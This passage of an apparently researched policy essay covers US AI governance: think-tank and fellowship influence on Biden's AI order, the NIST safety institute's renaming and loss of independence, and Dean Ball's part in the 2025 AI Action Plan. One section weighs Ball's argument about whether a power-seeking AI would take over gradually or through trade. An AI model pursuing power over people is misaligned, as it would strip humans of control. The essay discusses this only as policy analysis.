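- RAND and the fellows worked on the government's AI policy.
- The policy matched what they and their funders wanted.
- It would have been different without them.
- It served established AI companies at the expense of smaller rivals and the public.

The funding and the ties to companies are both well documented. In his letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz cited $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was one of the five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of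 a conflict of interest.

A RAND spokesperson acknowledged that RAND had made initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions, while the larger claim about substantial drafts comes from Politico. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to a different Senate committee on September 19, 2023. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the White House had presumably begun drafting by then and the official may have been recommending things he already knew it favoured.

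The evidence that fellows shaped the order is much weaker. In his letter to the commerce secretary, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz observed that agencies had hired only 150 people for AI jobs but had finished all the tasks due within 180 days. He asked who had done the work, and wrote that "the answer may be" staff on loan from outside groups. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows such loans, and agencies do not have to report them to the government's central personnel office. Without records, Cruz could do little more than guess.

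Having a fellow in the office is also a poor guide to what a senator did. Blumenthal, Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had one, but Blumenthal put licensing into his legislative framework, while the other three helped write a roadmap that left it out.

RAND's effect on the order can only be inferred. Amodei had publicly asked for safety tests, and seven companies had promised the White House in July to do more testing. Officials also had their own reasons to worry about weapons and cyberattacks. RAND's drafts may have decided details such as what companies had to report and at what threshold, but the White House would have wanted some such rule anyway.

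Cruz's claim that the reporting rule protected established companies is hard to reconcile with the threshold. The rule applied only to firms that could afford an enormous training run, so a startup with a smaller model had nothing to report under that provision. A better argument is that a fixed threshold will cover more firms as computing gets cheaper, and that a reporting system may be a first step towards licences.

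The critics quoted in Politico feared that attention to long-term risks would divert Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict the companies. Cruz had nearly the opposite complaint. He thought the network was producing too much regulation, and he dismissed the order's safety standards as "woke". Both sides believed that the big companies would gain, but they gave conflicting accounts of how.

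### The replies

Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it did "not take or advance particular policy positions" or screen applicants for ideology, and that the host offices decided what fellows worked on. A person close to the institute said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and had published criticisms of its more apocalyptic arguments.

This answers the accusation that the fellows follow orders from their funders, but not the objection of Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, to fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest. A conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it, which is why judges withdraw from cases involving their own investments. The fellowship could also affect policy by determining which specialists are available. If an office with no technical staff can get a specialist for free,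 and the specialists on offer have mostly studied AI and biotechnology, the office may come to think more about AI-made pathogens than about biased hiring software.

Many effective altruists support limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Horizon's profiles of two fellows mentioned work on such limits. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. National-security hawks also favour export controls, so Banks might have introduced the same bill without a fellow.

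RAND defended its involvement as part of its ordinary job. A spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, described its purpose as doing research and then sharing it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND later said that Matheny had played no role in writing the order. An AI researcher told Politico, in remarks quoted by the conservative outlet Liberty Nation, that RAND would have been giving technical assistance if it had helped officials carry out their own priorities, but that it ran an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions.

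That standard is stricter than Pielke's, because he objects only to advocates who pose as neutral. RAND had made its recommendations openly to a Senate committee, but the public learned of the drafts for the White House only from the press.

Ben Buchanan gave the most direct reply from a former official. Matheny had brought him into the White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on chip exports. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Georgetown kept paying his salary, but that in his case the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan said that he had kept strictly to the law and the ethics rules, and that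 he had answered only to Biden and senior White House aides. He also noted that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

The Washington Examiner, though critical, conceded that donors often choose people who already agree with them. This is probably the best explanation of the affair. Matheny and Buchanan did not need a donor's instructions to want limits on chip exports. But a donor can greatly increase the number of people with such views who are ready for a government job by funding a think tank on the scale that Open Philanthropy funded CSET, which was $97 million in three years.

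The fellowships were also small compared with ordinary lobbying. Lazzaro noted that five of the largest technology companies, including Google and Meta, spent almost $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Without the fellows, an office that lacked its own experts might get its technical advice from those companies. But lobbyists have to register and disclose their clients, while nobody had to publish a list of the fellows.

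### A network without a headquarters

Academic studies of the AI-safety community help explain how people can influence policy together without anyone directing them. In an ethnography summarised by *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) observed the community's online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described an epistemic community with strong roots in effective altruism, close personal networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. They also thought this fairly small group had outsized influence on policy and risked becoming a monoculture.

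Matheny's career fits the description. He founded CSET, two of whose former employees later ran Horizon's programmes. He hired Buchanan from CSET for the White House, then moved to RAND, which took in Horizon fellows. He also sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board. People who know one another's work can fill jobs quickly and vouch for the people they hire, but they are also less likely to hire someone who thinks they are all mistaken.

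*Epistemic Norms* proposes that the community publish its research and the results of attempts to find fault with it, so that outsiders can challenge its claims. That would do little for this dispute, which is more about jobs and money than research. A public register of outside-funded staff, similar to the list Cruz requested from the Commerce Department, would address it more directly.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recorded similar complaints from AI ethics researchers, who saw the AI-risk camp as better organised and better at getting sympathetic people into influential positions, and accused it of handling conflicts of interest badly. Some in the AI-risk camp deny that they have more resources. The paper also found that the two camps support many of the same policies, including strong regulation. This weakens any argument based on the order's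 content, since many people who disliked effective altruism also wanted the government to monitor AI companies.

### Christiano's appointment

Biden's order also gave work to the AI Safety Institute, which the administration set up in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, has a reputation for careful, politically neutral science. In mid-December, House Science Committee members from both parties complained about the new institute, saying that NIST had not announced a competitive process for its planned research grants, one of which might go to RAND. In February 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

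In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign because Raimondo was about to appoint Paul Christiano. The employees reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source claimed that he had been rushed through hiring without the staff's knowledge.

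VentureBeat's sources for this were at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many employees had threatened to leave. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not responded when the article appeared. The next month, the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* confirmed the appointment but did not mention threats to resign or a hurried process.

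Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists was the only person VentureBeat quoted by name. He considered Christiano "extremely qualified" to look into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, as the order had told NIST to do. He also welcomed quick hiring, since the order's deadlines required it. But he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive. They were used to measuring things that exist, and the institute was asking them to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists.

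Christiano was a computer scientist, not a weapons expert, so Kaushik's praise makes most sense as a judgement about testing. The Commerce Department said that, as head of AI safety, Christiano would design and run tests of frontier models for "capabilities of national security concern". He had started an early project for outside evaluation of such models, which became the nonprofit METR. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

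Raimondo called Christiano and the other new leaders "the best in their fields". Laurie Locascio, the head of NIST, expected them to help establish "the measurement science" behind safe AI, which implied they would continue the agency's tradition. The department also appointed people from other backgrounds. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, was to consult civil society groups, and Mark Latonero, who had worked on AI policy at NIST and the White House, led international work.

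The unnamed employees reportedly objected to Christiano's beliefs, while Cruz objected to his employment history. In his July letter, Cruz cited Christiano as an example of officials with close ties to dominant companies who might see other firms' confidential data. Cruz also wrongly called him head of the whole institute. Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021, but by 2026 he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which people worried about a revolving door between AI companies and the government can also cite. Neither objection came with an example of a test he had skewed, and VentureBeat's sources could not have had one because he had not yet started.

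### From AISI to CAISI

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, which ended the reporting rule but did not abolish the institute. A month later, Fortune (2025) described the institute as "effectively done for", after reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The institute survived, but its priorities changed. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, citing an earlier report in Wired, said that staff had instructions to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in the systems they evaluated.

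On June 3 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he wrote, though the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted his plan for the center, which would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries, and defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

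The center kept much of the work that Christiano was hired to do, even without "safety" in its name. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* listed its main tasks, which included voluntary agreements with AI developers and tests for abilities that might threaten national security. Trump's AI Action Plan added more tasks that July. Lutnick's examples did not include loss of control. The word "demonstrable" also puts the burden of proof on those who warn of a danger that nobody has yet seen, as Casado had wanted in the Senate forum.

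Researchers concerned with discrimination lost more. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, complained that the institute had gone from working with academics and civil society to being industry's "primary point of contact". But she traced the problem to the Biden years. At the institute's first public workshop, in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked for every group to consider civil society's concerns, such as bias. Instead, the society and technology group became one on safety and security.

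Oduro's account suggests why the testing survived a change of president. Weapons and cyberattacks worry both Republicans and Democrats, and AI-risk researchers had spent two years presenting their concerns in those terms, as Amodei did before the Senate in 2023. It is hard to say how much credit the researchers deserve, because the government saw AI as a contest with China and had its own reasons to keep people who could examine Chinese models.

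### The center loses directors and its public voice

The center had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reported that Burns left because the White House discovered he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was then in dispute. The White House's objection was enough to end his tenure, whereas the objections that agency employees reportedly raised to Christiano in 2024 did not stop his appointment.

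His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had no such history. He resigned after three months. The administration gave no reason, but an official said everyone had understood the appointment as temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman then took over as acting director while continuing to head NIST.

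Meanwhile, other parts of the government were competing for the center's work. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government oversight of the most advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found some of the order's tasks similar to those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. Neither order required licensing. The new one treated advanced models as tools with both civilian and military uses. AI-risk researchers could take some comfort from this, but the administration had probably changed its mind more because of the models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks than because of the researchers.

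The center gained little from the new interest in its subject. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the order into effect. The sources said that some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and had thought the order was giving a new group work that the center already did. OpenAI spoke up for the center in talks with the administration. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston denied any rift and said that "the entire administration is working closely together".

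In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software weaknesses, and left the center off the list of participants, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted. In August members of Congress began asking why the center's public reports had stopped.

### Reporting to the White House

By November the center had its third name, CAISSI, and still no permanent director. That month the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* revealed that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former government officials, who wanted anonymity to protect current staff. It did not name the office, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

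Critics worried that political appointees might alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out the policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center thought the administration was presenting model safety as a national-security matter, which would justify secrecy and sideline consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He argued that decisions of such consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

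The White House responded with a general statement that Trump had established the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI". The statement left unclear whom the center's staff now answered to and whether they could publish a finding that the White House disliked.

Supporters of the change argued that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center could use both, because its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's and its testing work is harder than it was in 2023. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is correct, so they can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. To catch it,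 a tester has to examine every step, which takes more work.

An independent tester is also of little use if it is ignored. Companies have begun hiring outside firms to evaluate their models, and Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role that left for government testing. One answer is that companies can limit what those firms see or stop using them, but they cannot choose or dismiss a government tester. That benefits the public much less, though, if the tester has to please a White House that wants the industry to police itself.

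Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law to make the center a permanent part of NIST. Such a law would stop a president from quietly abolishing it, but the center would remain inside a department whose secretary the president can fire. To protect the center's findings, Congress would also have to require it to publish them, perhaps leaving out details that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then compare its reports with what the companies and independent researchers had found. Since the center stopped publishing, outsiders have had no way to tell whether the White House has changed anything.

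## Dean Ball and the 2025 AI Action Plan

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, drafted the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which gave the center more work. He had earlier opposed California's most ambitious attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe, then published proposals with a researcher who thought such a catastrophe quite likely. After leaving the White House, he wrote an article with a former Biden adviser and joined OpenAI. Officials of the administration he had served also attacked him.

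### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack costing $500 million. The bill would have allowed the state's attorney general to sue companies that broke these rules, and it would have protected employees who reported dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in late September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them for something risky.

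Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, opposed the bill, but he did not think AI was harmless. Some opponents of regulation say that if a terrorist starts a pandemic with help from AI, the terrorist is liable and the AI company is not. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast on AI risk, Ball mocked this argument by saying he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda.

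His main worry about AI laws is that they are hard to undo. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said, meaning that early choices restrict later ones. His example was open-source AI, which might keep a few companies from gaining too much power. A law that made developers responsible for anything others did with a published model could end such releases, and the public might regret that only when it was too late.

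*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed regulating the large developers themselves, whereas Altman had wanted to license powerful models and IBM to regulate particular uses. One attraction of this approach is that rules for the whole company would also cover a model kept just below SB 1047's threshold, which could be nearly as dangerous as those above it.

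### Four proposals with Daniel Kokotajlo

About two weeks after the veto, Ball published an article with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity within a few years. TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) begins with their admission that they still disagreed about SB 1047. When they talked privately, however, they had found that they agreed about a good deal else. They proposed four measures:

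- **Disclosing new abilities.** When a leading company first sees that one of its systems has a major new ability, it should tell the public so, without having to explain how it got there. The company's own safety plan would define what counts as major. The AI Safety Institute could publish the news without naming the company.
- **Disclosing goals.** Companies should publish the documents that describe how they want their models to behave, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already done. Users could then tell whether strange behaviour was intended.
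- **Publishing safety cases.** A safety case is a company's argument that its model will do as intended, or at least will not cause a catastrophe. Companies could black out trade secrets, and no regulator would have to approve the argument.
- **Protecting whistleblowers.** Employees who report illegal conduct or extreme risks should have legal protection. Ball and Kokotajlo thought the last version of SB 1047 had got this nearly right.

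They could agree on these measures because none depended on which man was right about the danger. Both were deeply unsure how fast AI would improve, and both thought the public knew too little about what the companies were building. The disclosures would address one man's fear of bad laws by helping legislators understand what they were regulating, and the other's fear of catastrophe by helping outsiders see it coming. Each man could also expect them to prove him right. Both objected to a world-changing system being known only to a company and a few senior officials, which they called inconsistent with a republican form of government.

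The White House committee's similar argument in 2016 worked only if general AI was far away. The case for transparency holds even if a dangerous system is a year away, because the public then has more reason to know about it.

But the agreement was narrower than it looked. Ball and Kokotajlo said each measure could be a law or a voluntary promise, leaving open the kind of question that had divided people over SB 1047. They also did not say what should happen if a company published an unconvincing safety case and released the model anyway, though Kokotajlo would presumably want someone to stop it.

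The idea soon had other supporters. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* counted the pair and Bengio in a growing coalition for transparency. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* similarly argued that people disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and that disclosure could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether they need stricter rules.

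California then passed SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) praised it as landmark legislation in *AI raises the stakes for national security*. The law makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers, so it is much closer to what the TIME article proposed than SB 1047 was. Ball and Kokotajlo can claim only a little of the credit, because a group of experts Newsom consulted after his veto also recommended transparency.

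### Drafting the plan

Ball worked at OSTP from April to August 2025, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that plainly dislikes him. Most public information about how he and his colleagues drafted the plan comes from Ball himself, chiefly from a long interview in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*.

When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he also ordered a new AI plan, which OSTP had to write. Ball thought the office was handicapped because it controlled no money, could not give agencies orders, and had only 25 or 30 people, compared with the 150 he had heard it had under Biden. He sought advice from people who had worked there under every president since Bill Clinton. One told him to visit the agencies in person, which he found enormously useful. He had expected to need a grander title,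 but found that nobody cared about titles below the top rank. Officials invited people to meetings if they expected useful input, and few people in the building knew much about AI.

Ball was influential mainly because he "held the pen" for most of the process. Agencies commented on the draft, and when two of them wanted incompatible things, the person with the pen decided between them. In late May Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who also ran the National Security Council, reorganised the council's staff, and much of its AI work passed to OSTP, and so to Ball.

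By late April the draft was already about 75 per cent the same as the published version, and Ball had done most of the research before he took the job. He came to think that the White House is a poor place to develop ideas and that officials have to arrive with them "fully baked". If he is right, the people who argued with him in 2024 may have had a better chance of influencing the plan than anyone who lobbied him in the summer of 2025.

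The government also asked the public for comments and received slightly more than 10,000 responses. Ball said that a few were extremely useful, especially on how to supply data centres with power. He also heard from dairy farmers, but dropped the idea of a section on agriculture because he did not have enough proposals he felt sure of.

Normally every agency comments on the whole of a document like the Action Plan. Ball thought this would cause delays and leaks and let career officials with little connection to the subject interfere. So he showed each agency only the parts that concerned it, with enough surrounding text to understand them. The Commerce Department saw almost everything because the plan mentioned it so often. He described the result as 20 to 40 separate, simultaneous negotiations. Before some of them, he had an AI model play the agency so he could prepare for its objections.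 White House offices saw the full draft about a month before publication, while the agencies saw it only at the end.

This made the document coherent and quick to write, but also gave one adviser's judgement unusual weight. An agency that saw only its own few recommendations could correct mistakes in them but could hardly object to what the rest of the plan left out.

Trump, the vice president and five cabinet secretaries presented the plan on July 23. Its recommendations were not binding on agencies. Ball had expected newspapers to call the plan reckless, and he thought its warm reception made agencies more eager to carry it out. He left a few weeks later. He said that implementing the plan required people who knew how to work within the agencies, and that this was not what he was best at.

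### What the plan recommended

The plan begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Most of it is about winning that race through lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, more electricity and exports of American technology. It would also have agencies consider a state's AI regulations when awarding federal AI funding, though it says Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

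The plan also contains several things that AI-risk researchers had wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and thinks it may well kill everyone, went through them one at a time in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*.

The plan recommended a federal research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, which even its makers mostly cannot explain. Control means keeping a system within limits even if it tries to get round them. A robust model still behaves properly when somebody deliberately feeds it misleading input. The plan also proposed a hackathon in which outsiders would look for weaknesses of these kinds.

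On evaluations, the plan recommended guidelines to help agencies test AI for their own purposes, support for research on how to measure AI systems, and meetings with researchers at least twice a year. CAISI would lead tests of frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers, and compare American models with those of adversaries. Agencies would also try to recruit leading AI researchers.

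The section on incident response proposed that NIST and CAISI work with AI and cybersecurity companies on standards, procedures and portable equipment for emergency teams. Agencies would add AI to their existing instructions for responding to cyberattacks and encourage companies to share what they knew about weaknesses in AI systems. Mowshowitz liked this but wanted officials to prepare for a much wider range of accidents.

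For biosecurity, the plan focused on companies that make DNA to order, because someone who uses AI to design a dangerous virus still has to obtain the material. Laboratories with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The suppliers would also share information about suspicious customers, because someone refused by one company could otherwise try another. Screening is a second line of defence if AI can supply the knowledge an attacker lacks, as Amodei had warned, and an AI company's safeguards fail.

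The export-control measures included ways to check where advanced chips end up, help from the intelligence agencies in catching smugglers, new controls on chipmaking technology, and pressure on allies to adopt similar rules. Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by them because the same administration had been willing to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China.

Security officials had their own reasons to want reliable AI and export controls, so none of this proves that the researchers persuaded anybody. Mowshowitz similarly argued that, for now, making AI more secure also makes it more useful, because nobody can deploy a system they can't rely on.

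Very little of the TIME article got into the plan, which did not require companies to disclose new abilities or publish safety cases. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, released with the plan, came closest to Ball and Kokotajlo's proposals. It required companies that sold language models to the government to keep them free of built-in political bias, and let them comply partly by disclosing the instructions and specifications behind a model's behaviour. Ball and Kokotajlo had wanted companies to make such documents public, and for quite different reasons.

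### What the plan left out

The plan did not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence under any name, nor did it mention existential risk or loss of control. Even the White House committee of 2016 had described the fear of uncontrollable machines.

After leaving the government, Ball told 80,000 Hours that there was an 80 to 90 per cent chance of superintelligence within 20 years, and that he expected it in perhaps five to ten. His reason for leaving general AI out of the plan therefore could not have been that he thought it was science fiction. Mowshowitz's explanation was that the authors were preparing for it as well as they could without saying so. That is plausible, because a plan that needed approval from so many offices would have had more trouble getting it if it had predicted machines smarter than people.

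The silence on loss of control is different, because Ball himself thought the chance that a model would turn against humanity was low, though not zero. He argued that the most successful conquerors of modern times have been businesses, not countries, because war is expensive and destroys what the winner wants. An AI that wanted power would therefore, in his view, try to create enormous economic value. He also doubted that a takeover could happen overnight, since it takes years to connect AI to factories, weapons and other machinery.

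Trade protects people only while they have something to offer, which weakens the argument about incentives. In the same interview, Ball described a possible future where AI does nearly all mental work better than humans, a few people live on rents, and the rest mostly do small services for one another. An AI in that world would gain much less from trading with people, but the land and energy they used would still be valuable to it. Ball's gradual timetable might give governments time to notice the problem only if they were looking for it.

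### How people responded

Mowshowitz decided to ignore the plan's "potshots" and judge its proposals. He found them much better than he had expected and congratulated Ball by name. He complained that most of the provisions were too weak. The plan did not ensure that CAISI would test models before their release, for example, or specify what the government would do if CAISI found something alarming. He also thought the plan made a basic mistake in its section on diplomacy, which directed diplomats to promote innovation and left out safety. A country might reasonably put innovation first at home when competing with others, he argued, but international standards bind all the competing countries and so could make AI development safer for everybody.

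Mowshowitz also tried to explain why both camps seemed happy with the plan. Beff Jezos, the online name of a prominent accelerationist, sent Ball an admiring message, and Anthropic said it was encouraged. Mowshowitz thought worried people cared mostly about the plan's actions, while many of the unworried cared mostly about its tone. The worried had also lowered their expectations, and people on both sides wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, build more power stations and protect its chips.

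Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many AI-risk researchers write, objected that Mowshowitz had paid too little attention to the rhetoric. He had a good case. Officials who read that AI "will usher in" a golden age if America wins have little reason to slow down when a test goes badly, and a later White House can quote the plan's opening as easily as its recommendation on interpretability. After the two men talked, Mowshowitz conceded part of the point, saying he should have made it clearer that he thought the rhetoric and the administration's general direction on AI were terrible. He did not withdraw his praise for the proposals. Another reader urged him to concede nothing, arguing that plenty of people were already criticising Trump and few could explain which policies would work.

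Anthropic praised the plan in detail and asked for stronger export controls and for transparency standards, which were the main thing Ball and Kokotajlo had wanted. Elon Musk's xAI welcomed the plan as a step towards removing regulatory barriers.

Harlan Stewart of MIRI liked some of the plan but thought it failed to take the danger seriously. Sacks himself had once called AI a "potential successor species". Stewart thought the plan's precautions had neither the urgency nor the force of the Manhattan Project, Operation Warp Speed (which sped up Covid vaccines) or the Montreal Protocol (which protects the ozone layer), all of which governments had treated as emergencies. Mowshowitz called this fair, but added that people have to do what they can in the circumstances.

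Congressional Democrats were much more hostile. They said that the order on "woke" AI would push companies to adopt Trump's ideology, and that the plan could punish states for protecting the public without replacing their rules with federal ones. They also wanted safeguards for more powerful systems "such as Artificial General Intelligence". Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who follows AI policy, noted that the plan did not mention AGI. Mowshowitz shared the Democrats' concern about state laws, and thought that Trump's speech at the launch, which called for a single federal standard instead of 50 different ones, justified it better than the plan did.

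### The plan a year later

Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington research institute, counted 103 recommendations and looked for public evidence of progress on each. As of August 27, 2026, it sorted them as follows:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Public administrative output completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| Work in progress | 9 |
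| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

These figures are more favourable to the administration than they may seem, because an agency could score well just by publishing something. The audit found plenty of guidance, requests for information and new programmes, but much less evidence of finished projects.

CAISI's evaluations were among the more solid achievements. CAISI had published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary study with its British counterpart of how well a third, Kimi K3, could carry out cyberattacks. The Wilson Center could not find out whether any agency had used the results in a decision. By then CAISI had reportedly been told to stop publishing, and the White House had left it out of Gold Eagle, though the plan gave it a role in responding to incidents.

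The auditors found less progress on biosecurity. Rules from 2024 already required federally funded laboratories to buy from suppliers that said they screened orders. The plan had called for better enforcement and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, and the auditors found no sign of either, though they acknowledged that some of the work might be secret. On export controls, the administration had made no major changes to Biden's limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

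The measures that AI-risk researchers welcomed in 2025 had partly survived a year later, but Mowshowitz was right to worry that they lacked force.

### The article with Ben Buchanan

In May 2026, Ball wrote an article for the New York Times with Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser who helped design the limits on chip exports. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), they said they "disagree on plenty" but that the danger AI posed to national security deserved a careful response from both parties. They called for tighter export controls and mandatory safety audits of frontier models.

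Ball's position on audits had changed considerably. In 2024 he and Kokotajlo stressed that nobody would have to approve a company's safety case, and that companies might publish theirs voluntarily. Nineteen months later, he wanted the law to require an outside check, as SB 1047 would have done. The models had become far more capable in that time, so his change of mind may have had little to do with his co-authors.

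At the time, the administration was reportedly considering an executive order on vetting models, and in June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Ball criticised the order in a June 26 essay, which listed 35 recommendations and called the order's testing programme licensing in all but name. SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI, quoted another of Ball's lines: "Nobody I know in the Trump administration has any frontier AI experience." Ball also mentioned Burns's removal from CAISI.

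Ball's two positions are compatible, because an audit can be compulsory without giving officials an unwritten power to decide which models reach the public. His tone had changed, however. He had been generous towards Kokotajlo and Buchanan, but in February he had called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic "a psychotic power grab".

### OpenAI and the attacks of July

On June 18 Ball announced he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team, Strategic Futures, which would work on the company's internal governance and its policy towards frontier AI. He told Axios, in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, that the frontier laboratory was a new kind of institution and that he wanted to help shape it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said he and Ball would not always agree, "which is a good thing".

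Ball started on July 6, and within weeks he was publicly quarrelling with the administration. The quarrel began over Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released for anyone to download. It rivalled the best American models at a lower price. Ball wrote that the administration would eventually decide its best strategy was to create "regulatory risk" around Chinese models, so that American firms would avoid them for fear of trouble with the government.

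Sacks asked whether Ball was confessing to a strategy of regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to write rules that hurt its competitors. Ball replied that he was making a prediction and did not think it was a good idea. The Western Journal's *Pentagon Official Calls Ex-White House AI Architect 'Village Idiot'* quotes Sacks's answer that using regulatory uncertainty as a weapon was unacceptable "either way", and that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

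Ball also wrote that several federal departments had already barred their employees from using Chinese AI, on "ill-justified claims of danger", and that private firms had followed their example. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, replied that the restrictions came from an act of Congress and so from a "democratic process". Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* reported that he also called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot" and said there was a gap of about 40 points between Ball's actual IQ and Ball's own estimate of it.

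Sacks's charge deserves more attention than Michael's insult. OpenAI would gain if American firms became afraid to use free Chinese models, and Ball had just started working there. He had once described open-source AI as a possible check on the power of AI companies, but now he said that one probable outcome of a world dominated by open models was "full AI communism". His new job or a powerful free model from China may have affected his thinking. But he also called the government's warnings about Chinese AI ill-justified, which a lobbyist trying to scare firms away from it would be very unlikely to do.

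### How much of the plan did he write?

The New York Post then reported that White House officials were warning OpenAI that Ball could damage its relationship with the administration. Three of them, all anonymous, said he had exaggerated his part in the Action Plan. According to SmarterX's account of the story, they described him as a junior to mid-level analyst whose ideas his colleagues regularly ignored. One called him "at best a nuisance, and at worst irrelevant". OpenAI answered that Ball's job was research, not lobbying.

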